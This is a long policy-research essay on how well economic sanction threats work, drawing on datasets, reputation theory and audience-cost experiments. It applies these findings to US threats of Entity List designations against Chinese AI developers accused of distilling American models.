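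Washington imposed no sanctions in 69% of Drezner's 195 cases. It won significant concessions in two-thirds of those cases, compared with 41.7% of the cases in which it did impose sanctions. As Drezner argues, this is strong evidence of a selection effect, but the size of the gap depends on which cases are studied. In Morgan and Kobayashi's sample, the success rate was 39% when threats ended without sanctions (134 of 340) and 33% when sanctions were imposed.

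Drezner's tables also allow the step-by-step count.

| | Trade | Labour | Environment | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 86 | 33 | 76 | 195 |
| Significant concessions before imposition | 40 (47%) | 15 (45%) | 35 (46%) | 90 (46%) |
| No significant concessions | 46 | 18 | 41 | 105 |
| Washington then imposed | 15 (33%) | 7 (39%) | 38 (93%) | 60 (57%) |
| Significant concessions after imposition | 5 (33%) | 0 | 20 (53%) | 25 (42%) |

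The overall rate of imposition, 57%, is almost exactly the rate in TIES. But it is an average of very different habits. Washington followed through on nearly every environmental threat that had failed and on only a third of the trade threats. (Some of the trade threats it let go had won nominal concessions, meaning a new law that the target did not enforce, and Washington may have decided that this was good enough.)

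The second row is more surprising. Threats worked equally often in all three areas, though a target in an environmental dispute had far more reason to expect punishment than one in a trade dispute. If targets had paid close attention to how often the sender followed through, environmental threats should have worked more often. The three groups differ in many other ways, starting with what Washington was asking for, so this comparison can't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that a higher rate of enforcement automatically leads to more compliance.

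Carrying out threats did seem to matter. Over half of the targets that the United States sanctioned over environmental issues then gave in, many within days. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, who collected the cases, thinks they had only just realised that the threat was real.

Of the three groups, the trade disputes are the most similar to a conflict over distillation. They overlap with Washington's long campaign to make China enforce intellectual property rights. Drezner notes that Beijing responded to that campaign in much the same language of sovereignty that it used about human rights. If trade disputes are the right comparison, a developer that ignores a warning would be less likely to be punished than the TIES average suggests.

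### What makes a threat more likely to work

In 1991 the first Bush administration threatened to cancel a $10 billion housing loan to Israel unless it stopped building settlements in the occupied territories. Walentek and colleagues count this threat as a success but point out that nobody can say why it worked. Israel may have feared the economic loss, known its ally well enough to be sure the threat was serious, or seen that domestic politics prevented President Bush from backing down. Because a single case fits all of these explanations, researchers look for patterns across hundreds of cases.

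The expected cost to the target is the most dependable predictor of whether a threat succeeds. TIES coders rated this cost as minor, major or severe for each threatened sanction, based on news coverage at the time. Walentek and colleagues studied 280 threats that ended without sanctions being imposed, and found that each step up the scale multiplied the odds of success by 5.9, after allowing for other factors such as the sender's past commitment and the type of issue. A threat with a 25% chance of success at a minor cost would have about a 66% chance at a major one. Because the study leaves out threats that led to sanctions, it compares targets that yielded with senders that gave up, and does not estimate the chance that a new threat will work.

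A single regression is also weak evidence, because adding or dropping a few control variables can change the result. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) therefore tested eighteen factors proposed in earlier studies by running a regression with every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. It used the earlier version of TIES, which covers 1971 to 2000. A high cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution were associated with success almost regardless of which other factors were included, both for threats and for imposed sanctions.

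**International backing.** The finding about institutions counts against American threats over distillation, which Washington has made alone. Across TIES as a whole, multilateral sanctions also did better, with 51% succeeding under the strict definition, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. The Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, also considers multilateral cooperation a key determinant of success, and IAI (2026) reports that cooperation between the United States and the European Union on sanctions is declining steeply. Some of the apparent effect of institutions may arise because they join only the cases that are easy to agree on, but a company can replace one country's suppliers more easily than those of a whole coalition.

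**Dependence on the sender.** In *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*, Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013) tested whether threats work because they tell the target something new about the sender's determination or because the sender exploits the target's dependence on the link between them. They used a statistical model that treats the sender and target as making strategic choices, and found robust support for the dependence explanation and no evidence for the information one.

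The size of the effect of trade dependence is less certain. Walentek and colleagues found that the odds of yielding were about 1.5 times as high for a target that did 30% of its trade with the sender as for one that did 10%. Bapat and colleagues found that trade dependence helped imposed sanctions succeed but had no consistent effect on threats. National trade figures are also a poor guide to how dependent a company is. A Chinese developer may train nearly all its models on American chips even though China does a modest share of its trade with the United States.

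Morgan and Kobayashi compared 434 threats and found that those that stated clearly what the target had to change were more likely to succeed. Controlling for trade, alliances and type of government, they estimated that a threat with a one-in-ten chance of success when its demand is vague would have about a one-in-three chance when the demand is clear. Part of this difference may come from senders that make clear demands because they know exactly what they want and realistically expect to get it. Still, a target can't comply with a demand it doesn't understand, or trust that it will escape punishment if it tries. Washington has not said where legitimate distillation ends, so its demand on distillation is vague by this standard.

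The evidence on whether the sender's expected cost affects a threat's success is weak. In Morgan and Kobayashi's simplest model, threats succeeded about 23% of the time when that cost was minor and 8% when it was major or severe. The difference was no longer statistically significant once controls were added, and in Bapat and colleagues' many regressions the direction of the effect depended on which other variables were included. One reason may be the small number of cases with a sender cost above minor, which is at most about one in eighteen based on the summary figures in Walentek and colleagues.

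Bapat and colleagues found that threats of export restrictions and of financial sanctions tended to be less effective than other threats, though only about half of the regressions gave a significant result. Financial sanctions did better once senders had imposed them. The export result is closely relevant to threats of an Entity List designation. The financial result is less relevant to AI developers because the study counts cuts in foreign aid, which goes to governments, as financial sanctions.

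Walentek and colleagues measured diplomatic closeness by the number of alliance links needed to connect two countries. Neither closeness nor the sender's level of democracy predicted whether a threat would succeed, but both affected how threats compared with imposed sanctions. Threats had the advantage between direct allies and lost it as diplomatic distance grew. They also did better relative to imposed sanctions the more democratic the sender was. These two effects work in opposite directions when a democracy threatens a diplomatically distant rival, as when Washington threatens Beijing.

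The sender's record also seems to matter. A one-point rise in a sender's average past commitment, on a scale from one to three, doubled the odds that a threat would succeed. This result is consistent with Timothy Peterson's study of past backdowns.

### The bargaining model's failed test

Bargaining theory can explain why threats succeed more often when sanctions would do more harm to the target, but it is much worse at explaining finer details. Morgan and Kobayashi derived six predictions from the Morgan–Miers model and tested them against the threats in the chain above.

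The model fails most clearly in predicting when senders follow through. In the model, as in the worked example, a sender imposes sanctions less often when they would cost the target more. Senders in the data did the opposite, imposing sanctions in about 55% of failed threats when the expected cost to the target was minor and in about 66% when it was major or severe. The difference grew when Morgan and Kobayashi added controls. Governments may save heavy threats for disputes they take seriously, or may prefer penalties that hurt.

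The model also implies that threats work better when the sender cares more about the issue. Morgan and Kobayashi treated security disputes as the ones senders care about most, but found that threats over security succeeded about half as often as others, 11% against 23%. The model also implies that imposed sanctions succeed more often when they cost the sender more, but the results showed no such pattern and in some versions showed the opposite. The only prediction with much support was that threats fail more often when they are expensive for the sender, and, as described above, that result did not hold once controls were added.

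Morgan and Kobayashi tried several ways to find support for the theory. They dropped trade disputes, counted settlements as successes, and modelled how countries come to be threatened, using every pair of countries in every year from 1945 to 2005. Their results changed little. They conclude that senders and targets take very little account of each other, at least in the way the theory describes, and that researchers should look instead at law enforcement and at how businesses adapt.

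That conclusion seems too strong for some of the evidence. The coders could observe only what newspapers reported, not what a target believed about a sender, and the tests classify every cost as either high or low. In the test on security issues, a threat may fail because the target cares as much as the sender does, since disputes over territory or arms supplies matter a great deal to both. The test on sender costs rests on a small number of expensive cases. But the finding that senders impose sanctions more often when it hurts more is harder to dismiss, because it uses a variable with many more cases and holds across several versions of the analysis. Real governments do not seem to calibrate as finely as those in the model.

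Another study casts doubt on a different part of the theory, the idea that imposing sanctions shows a sender is serious. A sender can prove its resolve by doing something too burdensome for a bluffer. Whang and Kim (2015), in *International Signaling and Economic Sanctions*, estimated a model of this kind of signalling and found that sanctions usually burden the sender too little to separate serious senders from bluffers. As a result, targets rarely change their minds about a sender's resolve when it imposes sanctions. They do so much more often when it makes a military challenge.

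Washington gives up little by listing one AI developer compared with imposing a trade embargo, which makes the threat easy to believe. For the same reason, other developers may learn little from the listing about how far Washington would go if it had more to lose, for instance if Beijing threatened to cut off rare earths.

### What the records leave out

TIES coders worked mostly from published news, so they missed threats that officials made in private. Morgan and Kobayashi think it likely that many of the sanctions with no recorded threat followed a private one. For the 1990s, the standard collection lists five cases of Russian economic sanctions, 40% of which succeeded. Drezner found 39 Russian threats or sanctions in the same period, 59% of which succeeded. Both governments have reason to keep a successful threat quiet, the target because it gave in and the sender because it may not want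 to embarrass a friend. The published rates therefore probably understate how often threats work, at least where officials have good private channels. For example, an American official can warn a Chinese developer through its chip supplier without the press reporting it.

Other omissions push the figures the opposite way. Governments rarely make threats they expect to fail, so the threats in TIES are skewed toward those expected to succeed. Excluding standing laws has a more ambiguous effect. It removes thousands of meaningless successes but also real deterrence, and the Entity List is a standing threat of this kind. TIES mainly records compellence, so its rates should not be used to judge whether threats prevent actions that have not yet happened.

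A more basic problem is that every target in TIES is a country. Coders noted when a threat was aimed at business interests, but they recorded whether the government changed its policy and judged costs by the harm to the national economy. A penalty that would ruin one AI developer might count as minor for China. If the developer makes the decision, the cost to the developer should predict the result, and the strong effect of cost in TIES is encouraging for the sender. If Beijing makes it, the harm may be too small to change the decision.

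The imposition rates are harder to apply to threats against companies. Governments may carry out these threats more than 58% of the time, because they have less to lose from listing a company than from sanctioning a country, and U.S. officials can list one without a vote in Congress. But the risk of retaliation can hold them back even over one company. Many listings also come without warning, like the 359 impositions in TIES that followed no recorded threat, so they aren't evidence of whether warnings are credible.

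The data also stop in 2005, fourteen years before the United States put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. Morgan and colleagues had hoped to cover cases up to 2010 but gave up because information on recent cases was patchy and many were still ongoing.

### Whether newer data change the rates

The TIES dataset still ends in 2005. The project's website offers that version, *Initiation of Sanctions Cases, 1945-2005 (V.4.0)* by Morgan, Bapat and colleagues, with a file that corrects a few coding errors. Morgan's (2025) encyclopedia entry, *Sanction threats*, relies on the same dataset to claim that sanctions look much more useful when threats are included.

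The closest thing to an update is the EUSANCT dataset, introduced in Weber and Schneider (2022), *Post-Cold War sanctioning by the EU, the UN, and the US*. It covers 326 threatened and imposed sanctions by those three senders between 1989 and 2015. Weber and Schneider found that neither the use of sanctions nor their overall success grew over the period, and that the European Union and the United Nations appeared more successful than the United States, the most active sender. The difference between senders fits the earlier finding about international institutions, and the absence of a trend is mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on old rates. This is only a partial check, because EUSANCT merges and extends TIES and other collections and so shares many pre-2006 cases with TIES. How often threats work, or how often senders carry them out, could also have changed while the overall success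 rate stayed flat.

The Global Sanctions Data Base, though larger, leaves out sanctions that governments threatened but never imposed. The figures for threats that work at once (21%) and failed threats that senders carry out (58%) therefore still come from cases that began more than twenty years ago.

### A coding sheet for threats against AI developers

Six of the TIES variables are enough to compare a threat against an AI developer with these older cases, though their definitions need small changes because the target is a company. Whoever fills in the sheet should base the first four rows only on what was public when the sender made the threat, because it is hard to rate a commitment as strong after seeing it collapse.

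| Variable | TIES categories | How to apply it to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Clear or ambiguous | Clear if the developer can tell exactly what it has to stop or change |
| Expected cost to target | Minor, major or severe | Judge the harm to the developer's chips, cloud access, payments and users, and note separately whether its government is likely to cover the loss |
| Expected cost to sender | Minor, major or severe | Include lost sales by the sender's own companies and likely retaliation |
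| Strength of commitment | Weak, moderate or strong | Weak if officials say only that a penalty is possible; strong if they set a date or publish a draft order |
| Carried out | Yes or no | Yes only if the sender penalises this developer for the conduct it named; a listing for something else does not count |
| Outcome | Target yields partly or completely, negotiated settlement, stalemate, sender gives in, or unknown | Record whether it came before or after imposition, and use "unknown" if nobody outside the company can tell whether its conduct changed |

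The one-year rule for threats that fade from the news carries over unchanged.

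## What an unenforced threat does to the next one

After Chinese troops crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, the US Congress spent a decade debating whether to end China's most-favoured-nation status, which gave Chinese exports ordinary low tariffs and had to be renewed every year. Washington repeatedly threatened to withhold the status unless China improved its human rights record. China refused, and Washington renewed it each time. American companies lobbied hard for renewal, and a business group estimated that ending the status could cost 100,000 American jobs. In 1994 President Clinton stopped linking renewal to human rights.

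On the coding sheet above, that episode counts as a series of unenforced threats. Kleinberg (2008) begins the doctoral dissertation *Reputations in Economic Coercion* with this episode and asks whether a government that keeps backing down gains less from its later threats.

### Measuring a sender's record

Kleinberg gave each sender a yearly score, the share of its resisted threats, up to the year before, that it followed with sanctions. A government that had imposed sanctions after seven of ten resisted threats scores 0.7. Threats that worked at once do not count. A government making its first threat starts at 0.5 because the target has no history to judge it by.

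The test covers 275 threats made by 30 senders between 1971 and 2000, taken from an early version of TIES. Targets yielded or settled before sanctions were imposed in 92 cases, senders imposed sanctions in 98, and senders backed down in 85. Threats from senders with higher scores worked more often, after controlling for trade dependence, military power, the clarity of the threat and several other factors. At the average score, 0.685, a threat had a 28.7% chance of working before sanctions were imposed. At 0.859, one standard deviation higher, the chance was 38.1%. Kleinberg's coefficient implies a chance of about 21% for a sender at 0.5. The result held for both outright concessions and negotiated settlements, and after controlling for the United States, which made over half the threats.

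These figures are a poor guide to the effect of a single backdown. If a government has sanctioned 130 of 190 defiant targets and then lets one go, its score drops from 0.684 to 0.681. On the same coefficient, that lowers its next threat's chance of success by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Because the score hardly moves for governments that make many threats, the estimate probably rests mostly on differences between countries, and governments that usually carry out their threats may differ from the rest in ways the controls don't capture. The score also changes only when a case closes, so an Entity List entry with no end date would never affect it.

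Five years later, Timothy Peterson's *Sending a Message* studied a question closer to the one a developer faces, whether a target's response to an American threat depends on how the United States recently treated other targets that resisted. Using threats from 1971 to 2000, Peterson found strong evidence that targets were less likely to yield if the United States had recently backed down, and somewhat weaker evidence that they were more likely to yield if it had recently imposed sanctions.

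Every threat in that study came from one country, so differences between senders can't explain the result, but the timing of the threats might. A president tends to back down when business is lobbying hard or an ally has objected, and those conditions may well last until the next threat. The next target might then defy Washington because it sees that Washington is in a weak position, not because it learned anything from the earlier retreat.

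Kleinberg also found no sign that targets care most about how the sender treated them in particular. A sender's record against the same target had almost no effect on the outcome, even in the 188 cases where the same sender and target met more than once. Kleinberg warns that most targets may have had too few direct encounters to learn from. Still, the finding suggests that a developer Washington has never threatened would judge a threat by what happened to other targets.

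Evidence on how onlookers react to imposed sanctions is thinner. In *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, Venteicher (2009) tested the common belief that sanctioning one country warns others like it. The test compared US relations with the target's neighbours, and with governments known for human rights abuses, before and after a sanction. Venteicher found no direct evidence that these onlookers responded, and suspected that the data were too coarse to detect a signal or that onlookers noticed it and ignored it. General relations with Washington are a crude measure of whether a government has heeded a warning, so this null result carries little weight by itself, though it agrees with Peterson's weaker evidence on imposition.

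### Whether targets look at the past at all

Scholars of military threats have argued for decades over whether leaders learn from each other's past behaviour. Daryl Press holds that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests behind it at the time. Hitler in the 1930s, and the American and British officials facing repeated Soviet pressure over Berlin, had plenty of past behaviour to go on, but they did not discuss it when judging whether the other side would stand firm.

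Jonathan Mercer argues that leaders attribute a rival's backing down to circumstances and its standing firm to character, so a government can earn a reputation for toughness among its enemies but never one for weakness. Peterson's results lean the other way, with clearer evidence that backing down hurts a government's credibility than that standing firm helps it.

In *What American Credibility Myth?*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016) defend the view that reputation matters by counting how often states faced new challenges after earlier disputes. States that had given in were twice as likely to face another challenge, and states that had fought and won faced fewer. After a state gave in, challenges from the same opponent increased most, but other states also challenged it more often, and the effect outlasted a change of leader.

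Scholars who think reputation matters have two answers to Press. First, past behaviour shapes a leader's view of how much an opponent cares, so a leader who talks only about the opponent's interests may still be relying on its record. Second, reputation matters most before a crisis begins. Argentina's foreign minister in 1982 noted that Britain had negotiated over Suez and had abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia, and concluded that it would not fight for the Falkland Islands. Once Argentina had invaded, British ships and speeches were much better evidence of whether Britain would fight than Suez was. A researcher who studied only the crisis would miss the record that helped cause it.

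The point about timing also applies to sanctions, and it suggests that the studies of threats understate the damage from not enforcing them. Kleinberg and Peterson could examine only threats that senders made. A government that knows others doubt its threats may make fewer of them or demand less, and more companies may start doing what it dislikes. For AI, that would mean more developers distilling American models, which counts of failed threats would not include.

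Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, whose work Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo were criticising, replied in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016). She mainly objects that they used whether a state won or lost its last dispute as the measure of its reputation for resolve. A state may lose because it is weak, and weak states attract challenges however determined others think they are. The objection is a good one, but it applies less to Kleinberg and Peterson, who recorded whether the sender carried out its threat rather than who won.

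She finds that between 1945 and 2007 the United States always followed through when it used military threats to make another state change course in a crisis, yet since the Cold War those threats have failed more often than not. A perfect record is therefore not enough to make threats work. But because the record she studied never varied, it can't show that a worse one would do no harm. She also accepts that targets would be unlikely to take US demands seriously if the United States never followed through on anything.

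Both sides cite Saddam Hussein. Pfundstein Chamberlain stresses that Saddam expected an American attack in 2003 and resisted anyway. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo stress that he thought Americans would not accept heavy casualties, a conclusion he drew from their withdrawals from Lebanon after the 1983 bombing and from Somalia a decade later. The two accounts are compatible, since Saddam seems to have studied the record to judge how long Washington would keep fighting once it had started.

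A developer may fully expect Washington to put it on the Entity List and still doubt that officials would pursue its new subsidiaries, or keep the penalties in place if Beijing cut off rare earths. A long history of listings would not remove that doubt, because it shows only that Washington is willing to impose penalties, which is no guarantee that it will enforce or maintain them.

### Governments that change their minds

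A sender's past behaviour helps a target judge its next threat only if the sender's resolve lasts. Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, models two disputes in a row. In each, a challenger makes an offer to a defender without knowing how willing the defender is to fight. In the model, the similarity between the defender's resolve in the first dispute and in the second can vary. For sanctions, the defender corresponds to the government that might impose a penalty, since its resolve is the one in doubt.

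Reputations for resolve form most easily when resolve is fairly stable but could still change. If it changes too easily between disputes, nobody learns anything useful from the first one and no reputation forms. Reputations also fail to form when resolve is too stable. A determined defender can prove itself only by refusing an offer that a weak one would accept, and accepting marks the weak defender as weak in the next dispute. The longer a weak defender expects to stay weak, the more it gains from being mistaken for a determined one, and the better the offer it needs before it will accept. Past some point the challenger will not offer enough, so weak defenders stand firm too, and standing firm no longer distinguishes the determined ones.

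A simplified calculation, which is not Sartori's, shows what instability does to a record. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability $r$ that Washington is currently determined to punish defiance, and a probability $s$ that this attitude will be the same when the next dispute comes. Otherwise it flips. The developer should then expect a determined Washington next time with probability

$$sr + (1-s)(1-r).$$

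If Washington backs down, the developer's belief that it is determined, $r$, might be 0.2. If the chance $s$ that Washington's resolve stays the same until the next threat is 0.9, the developer puts the chance of facing a determined Washington next time at 26%. If $s$ is only 0.6, it puts that chance at 44%. If Washington instead carries out its threat and $r$ rises to 0.8, the same two values of $s$ give 74% and 56%. The more changeable a government is, the less a backdown hurts the credibility of its next threat, and the less enforcement helps it.

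Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's result on new leaders suggests that observers still consider a country's record after an election, the most obvious time for its policy to reverse. The statutes and the committee that runs the Entity List also stay in place when a president leaves. Reversals within one administration, like those on listing subsidiaries and on selling H200 chips to China, may make American resolve harder to judge than a change of president does. If that resolve depends on relations with Beijing, a Chinese developer would do better to watch the truce than to study past listings, which is close to what Press says leaders do.

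In Sartori's model, toughness also proves little when everyone expects a much bigger dispute later, because even a half-hearted government then has reason to look tough now. Sartori's example is the Korean War. Insofar as American leaders expected crises in Europe to follow, fighting in Korea was unlikely to earn them a reputation. Similarly, if developers think Washington is preparing for a larger fight over far more capable Chinese models, they may discount a listing over distillation as an attempt to look tough before that fight.

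### How quickly a developer might stop believing

How much a few unenforced threats matter depends on how sure the developer already was about whether the state would follow through. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real company.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that Washington will punish defiance at 60%. One way to describe its confidence is to ask how many past cases that belief is worth. A developer that has followed American policy for years might hold it as firmly as if it had seen ten defied threats and six penalties. A start-up might have the same 60% in mind on the strength of two cases' worth of news and gossip, which splits into 1.2 penalties and 0.8 backdowns. Statisticians write these as Beta(6, 4) and Beta(1.2, 0.8) distributions. After $e$ more enforced threats and $u$ more unenforced ones, a developer that began with Beta($a$,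 $b$) should expect enforcement with probability

$$\frac{a + e}{a + b + e + u}.$$

| Expected chance of enforcement | Firm belief, Beta(6, 4) | Weak belief, Beta(1.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% |
| After one unenforced threat | 55% | 40% |
| After two | 50% | 30% |
| After three | 46% | 24% |
| After three, then one enforced | 50% | 37% |

In the worked example of the bargaining game, a weak developer yields only if it puts the chance of a listing above 50%. The experienced developer's estimate falls to 50% after two unenforced threats and below 50% after the third. One unenforced threat is enough to bring the start-up's estimate to 50% or below. If the state then enforces one threat, the experienced developer's estimate returns to 50%, but the start-up would need to see three enforced threats before its estimate rose above 50%.

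Either of them needs five enforcements to get back to 60%. When a target expects enforcement 60% of the time, three penalties offset two backdowns, so a government that has let three threats lapse needs four and a half penalties to make up for them. Any target that expects enforcement more often than not will be more surprised by a backdown than by a penalty, and will adjust its expectations further. This may partly explain Peterson's lopsided result. Senders in TIES carried out between 58% and 79% of the threats that had failed, so a target that knew roughly how often this happened had more to learn from a backdown.

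The arithmetic assumes that Washington enforces its threats at a fixed rate, which the developer estimates by counting cases. A real company would give less weight to old cases, and probably also to a backdown with an obvious one-off cause. If the developer gives three unenforced threats a quarter of their normal weight, the firm belief falls only to 56% and the weak one to 44%.

### The American record since 2024

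Developers weighing an American threat in late 2026 can look at many recent cases. According to Bloomberg's *Trump carries out one in four tariff threats* (2026), two Bloomberg economists reviewed 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and late January 2026. Trump had followed through on about a quarter. He had withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43%, and he sometimes declared a win when he withdrew one.

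Bloomberg's figure of a quarter is better compared with the 46% of all TIES threats that ended in sanctions than with the 58%, because the Bloomberg count and the 46% both include threats that worked. The Bloomberg count also includes some threats that were still pending. Trump's follow-through was probably below the historical average, though by less than the headline figure suggests. The threats he dropped tended to be the most dramatic ones, including those that put the trade truce with China at risk, and this is more informative for a Chinese company than the overall rate.

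By the summer of 2026 foreign governments were reacting less to Trump's threats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump keeps making threats. Washington and the world have stopped flinching* (2026). More than 75 governments had hurried to negotiate after his first large tariff announcement in April 2025, but Britain, France and Mexico shrugged off a new round in July 2026. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said of Trump's daily announcements that "we don't take them so seriously anymore". One European diplomat called the threats over Greenland a turning point because they went away when Europe united against them.

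This looks like the reputational damage that Peterson's study would predict, but it is hard to separate from other causes. By then courts had limited the president's tariff powers, Congress had resisted some demands and Trump's poll numbers had fallen. A government that considered only Trump's strength at the time, and not his past threats, would also have worried less. Mexico's economy minister dismissed the July tariffs on the grounds that one tariff was simply replacing another, which is a judgement about cost, not about bluffing.

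Washington carried out some of the threats that failed. Brazil convicted its former president Jair Bolsonaro despite a 50% American tariff meant to stop the prosecution, and Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz closed under bombing. Neither case is evidence that a backdown weakened a later threat. The bombing also makes it risky to assume that Trump will back down. "He doesn't always chicken out," said a diplomat who described colleagues learning to ignore Trump's outbursts.

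Traders use the acronym "TACO", for "Trump Always Chickens Out", to describe threats that Trump drops. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Donald Trump, 'The Art of the Deal' and the 'TACO' myth* disputes the label. It treats many apparent retreats as moves from an extreme opening demand to a position that Washington can sustain and that still leaves it better off than before. If the target conceded something, the case belongs with the negotiated settlements, and Kleinberg would count it as a success. Washington dropped its Greenland tariffs for a vague framework that Denmark never accepted, which is hard to call a settlement.

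### Which cases count

A developer still has to decide which of these cases resemble its own, and the research is conflicting. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, like Sartori, expect cases with the same parties or a similar dispute to matter most. Kleinberg found that a sender's whole record predicted success, while its record against the same target did not. Drezner found that environmental threats worked no more often than trade threats, even though the environmental threats were enforced much more strictly, which is also evidence against narrow comparisons.

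Threats against Chinese developers come from officials with different powers. Bessent's post threatened both financial sanctions, which his own department controls, and Entity List designations, which need votes from other departments on an interagency committee. A developer might trust the Treasury to use its own powers and still doubt that the committee will act. If it believes the president settles every serious question about China, it should disregard which department made the threat and give considerable weight to his record on tariffs.

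Tariffs raise prices for American consumers, and the president can announce them in a social media post. Most Americans would not notice the effects of a listing. Washington has been far readier to list Chinese technology firms than to carry out its largest tariff threats, so a developer would be unwise to infer from the tariff record that a threatened listing will follow only a quarter of the time. Many listings followed no public threat, and Kleinberg leaves these out of the score. A developer probably would not ignore them, since they show that Washington is willing to use the penalty, though they don't show whether it does so when someone ignores a warning.

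Developers can learn little about how Washington will respond to distillation from its listing of companies for diverting chips or helping China's military. The best evidence would be what happened to another AI company after Washington told it to stop distilling. Until there are several such cases, developers will have to judge from related ones, and the beliefs they form that way are likely to be weak and change quickly. The first few distillation threats may therefore affect developers' beliefs much more than later ones, whether or not Washington enforces them.

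How clear the threat was also affects how much of a failure it becomes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo suggest that an astute president sounds completely committed only when backing down is not an option, and leaves some room for retreat otherwise. Bessent's phrase "on the table" left plenty of room. If nothing happens, officials can say that they promised nothing, and a developer can't be sure that it has seen a bluff. The price is that vague threats seem to work less often in the first place. The domestic cost of retreating does not seem to restrain governments much either. In Kleinberg's sample, democracies let 71 threats drop after the target refused to yield. (Experiments test more directly whether voters punish such retreats.)

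Washington can also hurt a company without announcing anything, by refusing its suppliers' licence applications or by letting a chipmaker know that a customer is under investigation. The company learns that the threat was real, but other developers learn it only if the news gets out, so a quiet penalty does little for Washington's reputation for carrying out threats, however much it damages the target. Secrecy also protects a government that backs down, because only the few people who knew of a private warning can see that it came to nothing.

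A threatening government is worst off when it privately decides to punish a developer and shelves the decision, and the public later finds out, as happened when the administration held back its listing of DeepSeek. Developers then learn that officials found the case for punishment convincing but cared more about avoiding trouble with Beijing.

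## Experiments on threats, backing down and reassurance

A government that drops a threat may also lose support at home. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that this loss, known as an audience cost, makes public threats more believable, because a target that knows voters will punish a retreat has less reason to expect one. The loss is hard to measure from past cases, because leaders who would lose a lot of support by backing down avoid making empty threats, and the retreats on record are mostly those that did leaders little harm.

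Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who backs down. Typically the researcher writes several versions of a news story about a crisis, gives them to readers at random and asks what they think of the president. Any large difference between the groups then comes from what they read, not from which presidents tend to bluff.

### What voters hold against a leader

The best-known test is Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). A sample of American adults read that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion ended the same way in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

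Fearon's argument also depends on the target seeing this cost. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this on 1,404 Americans, with the United States as the target. In the scenario, a foreign country threatens to remove an American base by force, the United States keeps the base, and the foreign country does nothing. The share of participants who thought that country's people would approve of their leader was 28.6 percentage points lower than in a version without the threat. The drop was 27 points when the country was a democracy and 30 when it was a dictatorship, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If targets think this way, American elections add no credibility to Washington's threats against Chinese companies.

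It is less clear why voters disapprove of leaders who back down. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos, 2019) describes experiments by Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis that point to competence, meaning a leader's ability to get the result voters want or expect. Perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. When Nomikos and Sambanis told participants whether Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed, the measured audience cost changed. They also found that Americans disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, which is hard to explain if the concern is America's reputation. On this view, a president who drops a threat but can point to a concession, even a hollow one, may lose little approval.

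Fearon's audience cost is the political cost of backing down from a threat compared with never having made it. Once the target has refused, though, the leader must either back down or follow through. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, therefore measured approval after every possible outcome, including war. If voters dislike a war more than a retreat, an audience cost does little to make the threat believable.

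Comparisons of backing down with following through on economic threats give conflicting results, depending on the penalty. *Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs* (Thomson 2016) reports a December 2011 experiment in which 657 American adults read that Kazakhstan had invaded Uzbekistan and that the president had promised either sanctions or troops. They then rated the president from 0 to 10.

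| Threat | Approval if carried out | Approval if dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | 7.20 | 3.80 | 3.40 |
| Military force | 6.04 | 4.82 | 1.22 |

People punished backing down from sanctions more, apparently because they had wanted the sanctions. With tariffs, the result was the opposite. Casler and Clark (2021), in *Trade Rage*, surveyed Americans in 2019, during the first trade war with China, and found that they rated a president lower for threatening tariffs and lower again for imposing them, but generally supported backing down. Participants' written answers suggested they feared higher prices. Mansfield and Solodoch (2024), in *Political Costs of Trade War Tariffs*, found that actual support for Donald Trump also fell in June 2018, right after China announced retaliation.

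### Whether a threat against a foreign AI company would cost votes

A threat to list a Chinese AI developer partly resembles both cases. The listing would cost most American households nothing, so, unlike with tariffs, they would have no reason to welcome a retreat. But they would have little reason to resent one either, since copying a chatbot's answers is far less serious than invading Uzbekistan. American companies that build on the developer's open-weight models would probably be relieved by a retreat.

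The bigger obstacle is attention, because a survey experiment shows the story to every participant, whereas most voters will never learn that a Treasury secretary's post about distillation led to no action. If one voter in fifty noticed, and those who did reacted as strongly as Tomz's participants, disapproval would rise by about a third of a percentage point. Consistent with this, *Experience Open to Interpretation*, a study of American sanctions and presidential popularity, found that approval did not rise after a president imposed sanctions or fall after an empty threat. Presidents were more likely to carry out a sanctions threat after a period of low approval, so they may be trying to impress voters who aren't paying attention.

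People seem to punish even Trump for empty threats when they notice them. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that Republicans and Democrats punished him about equally for an empty threat, and that both were more forgiving when he said that backing down served America's interest. He could easily use that excuse over a Chinese developer, especially during trade talks.

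So the general public probably adds almost nothing to the credibility of a threat against a foreign AI company. Members of Congress and the American labs whose models the company copied would notice a retreat and could make it awkward, but the surveys above did not examine them separately. *US Public and Economic Coercion* (2026) describes an experiment, now under way, that is closer to the AI case. It is designed to measure how much Americans would pay for tariffs, sanctions or export controls, and whether the amount depends on the target's relations with the United States.

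### Threats that cost nothing to make

Without an audience, a threat is what economists call cheap talk, a message that carries no penalty for the sender and doesn't bind it to anything. In standard theory, such a threat has no effect when the two sides want opposite things, because every sender would make it, whether serious or not, and so the target learns nothing from it.

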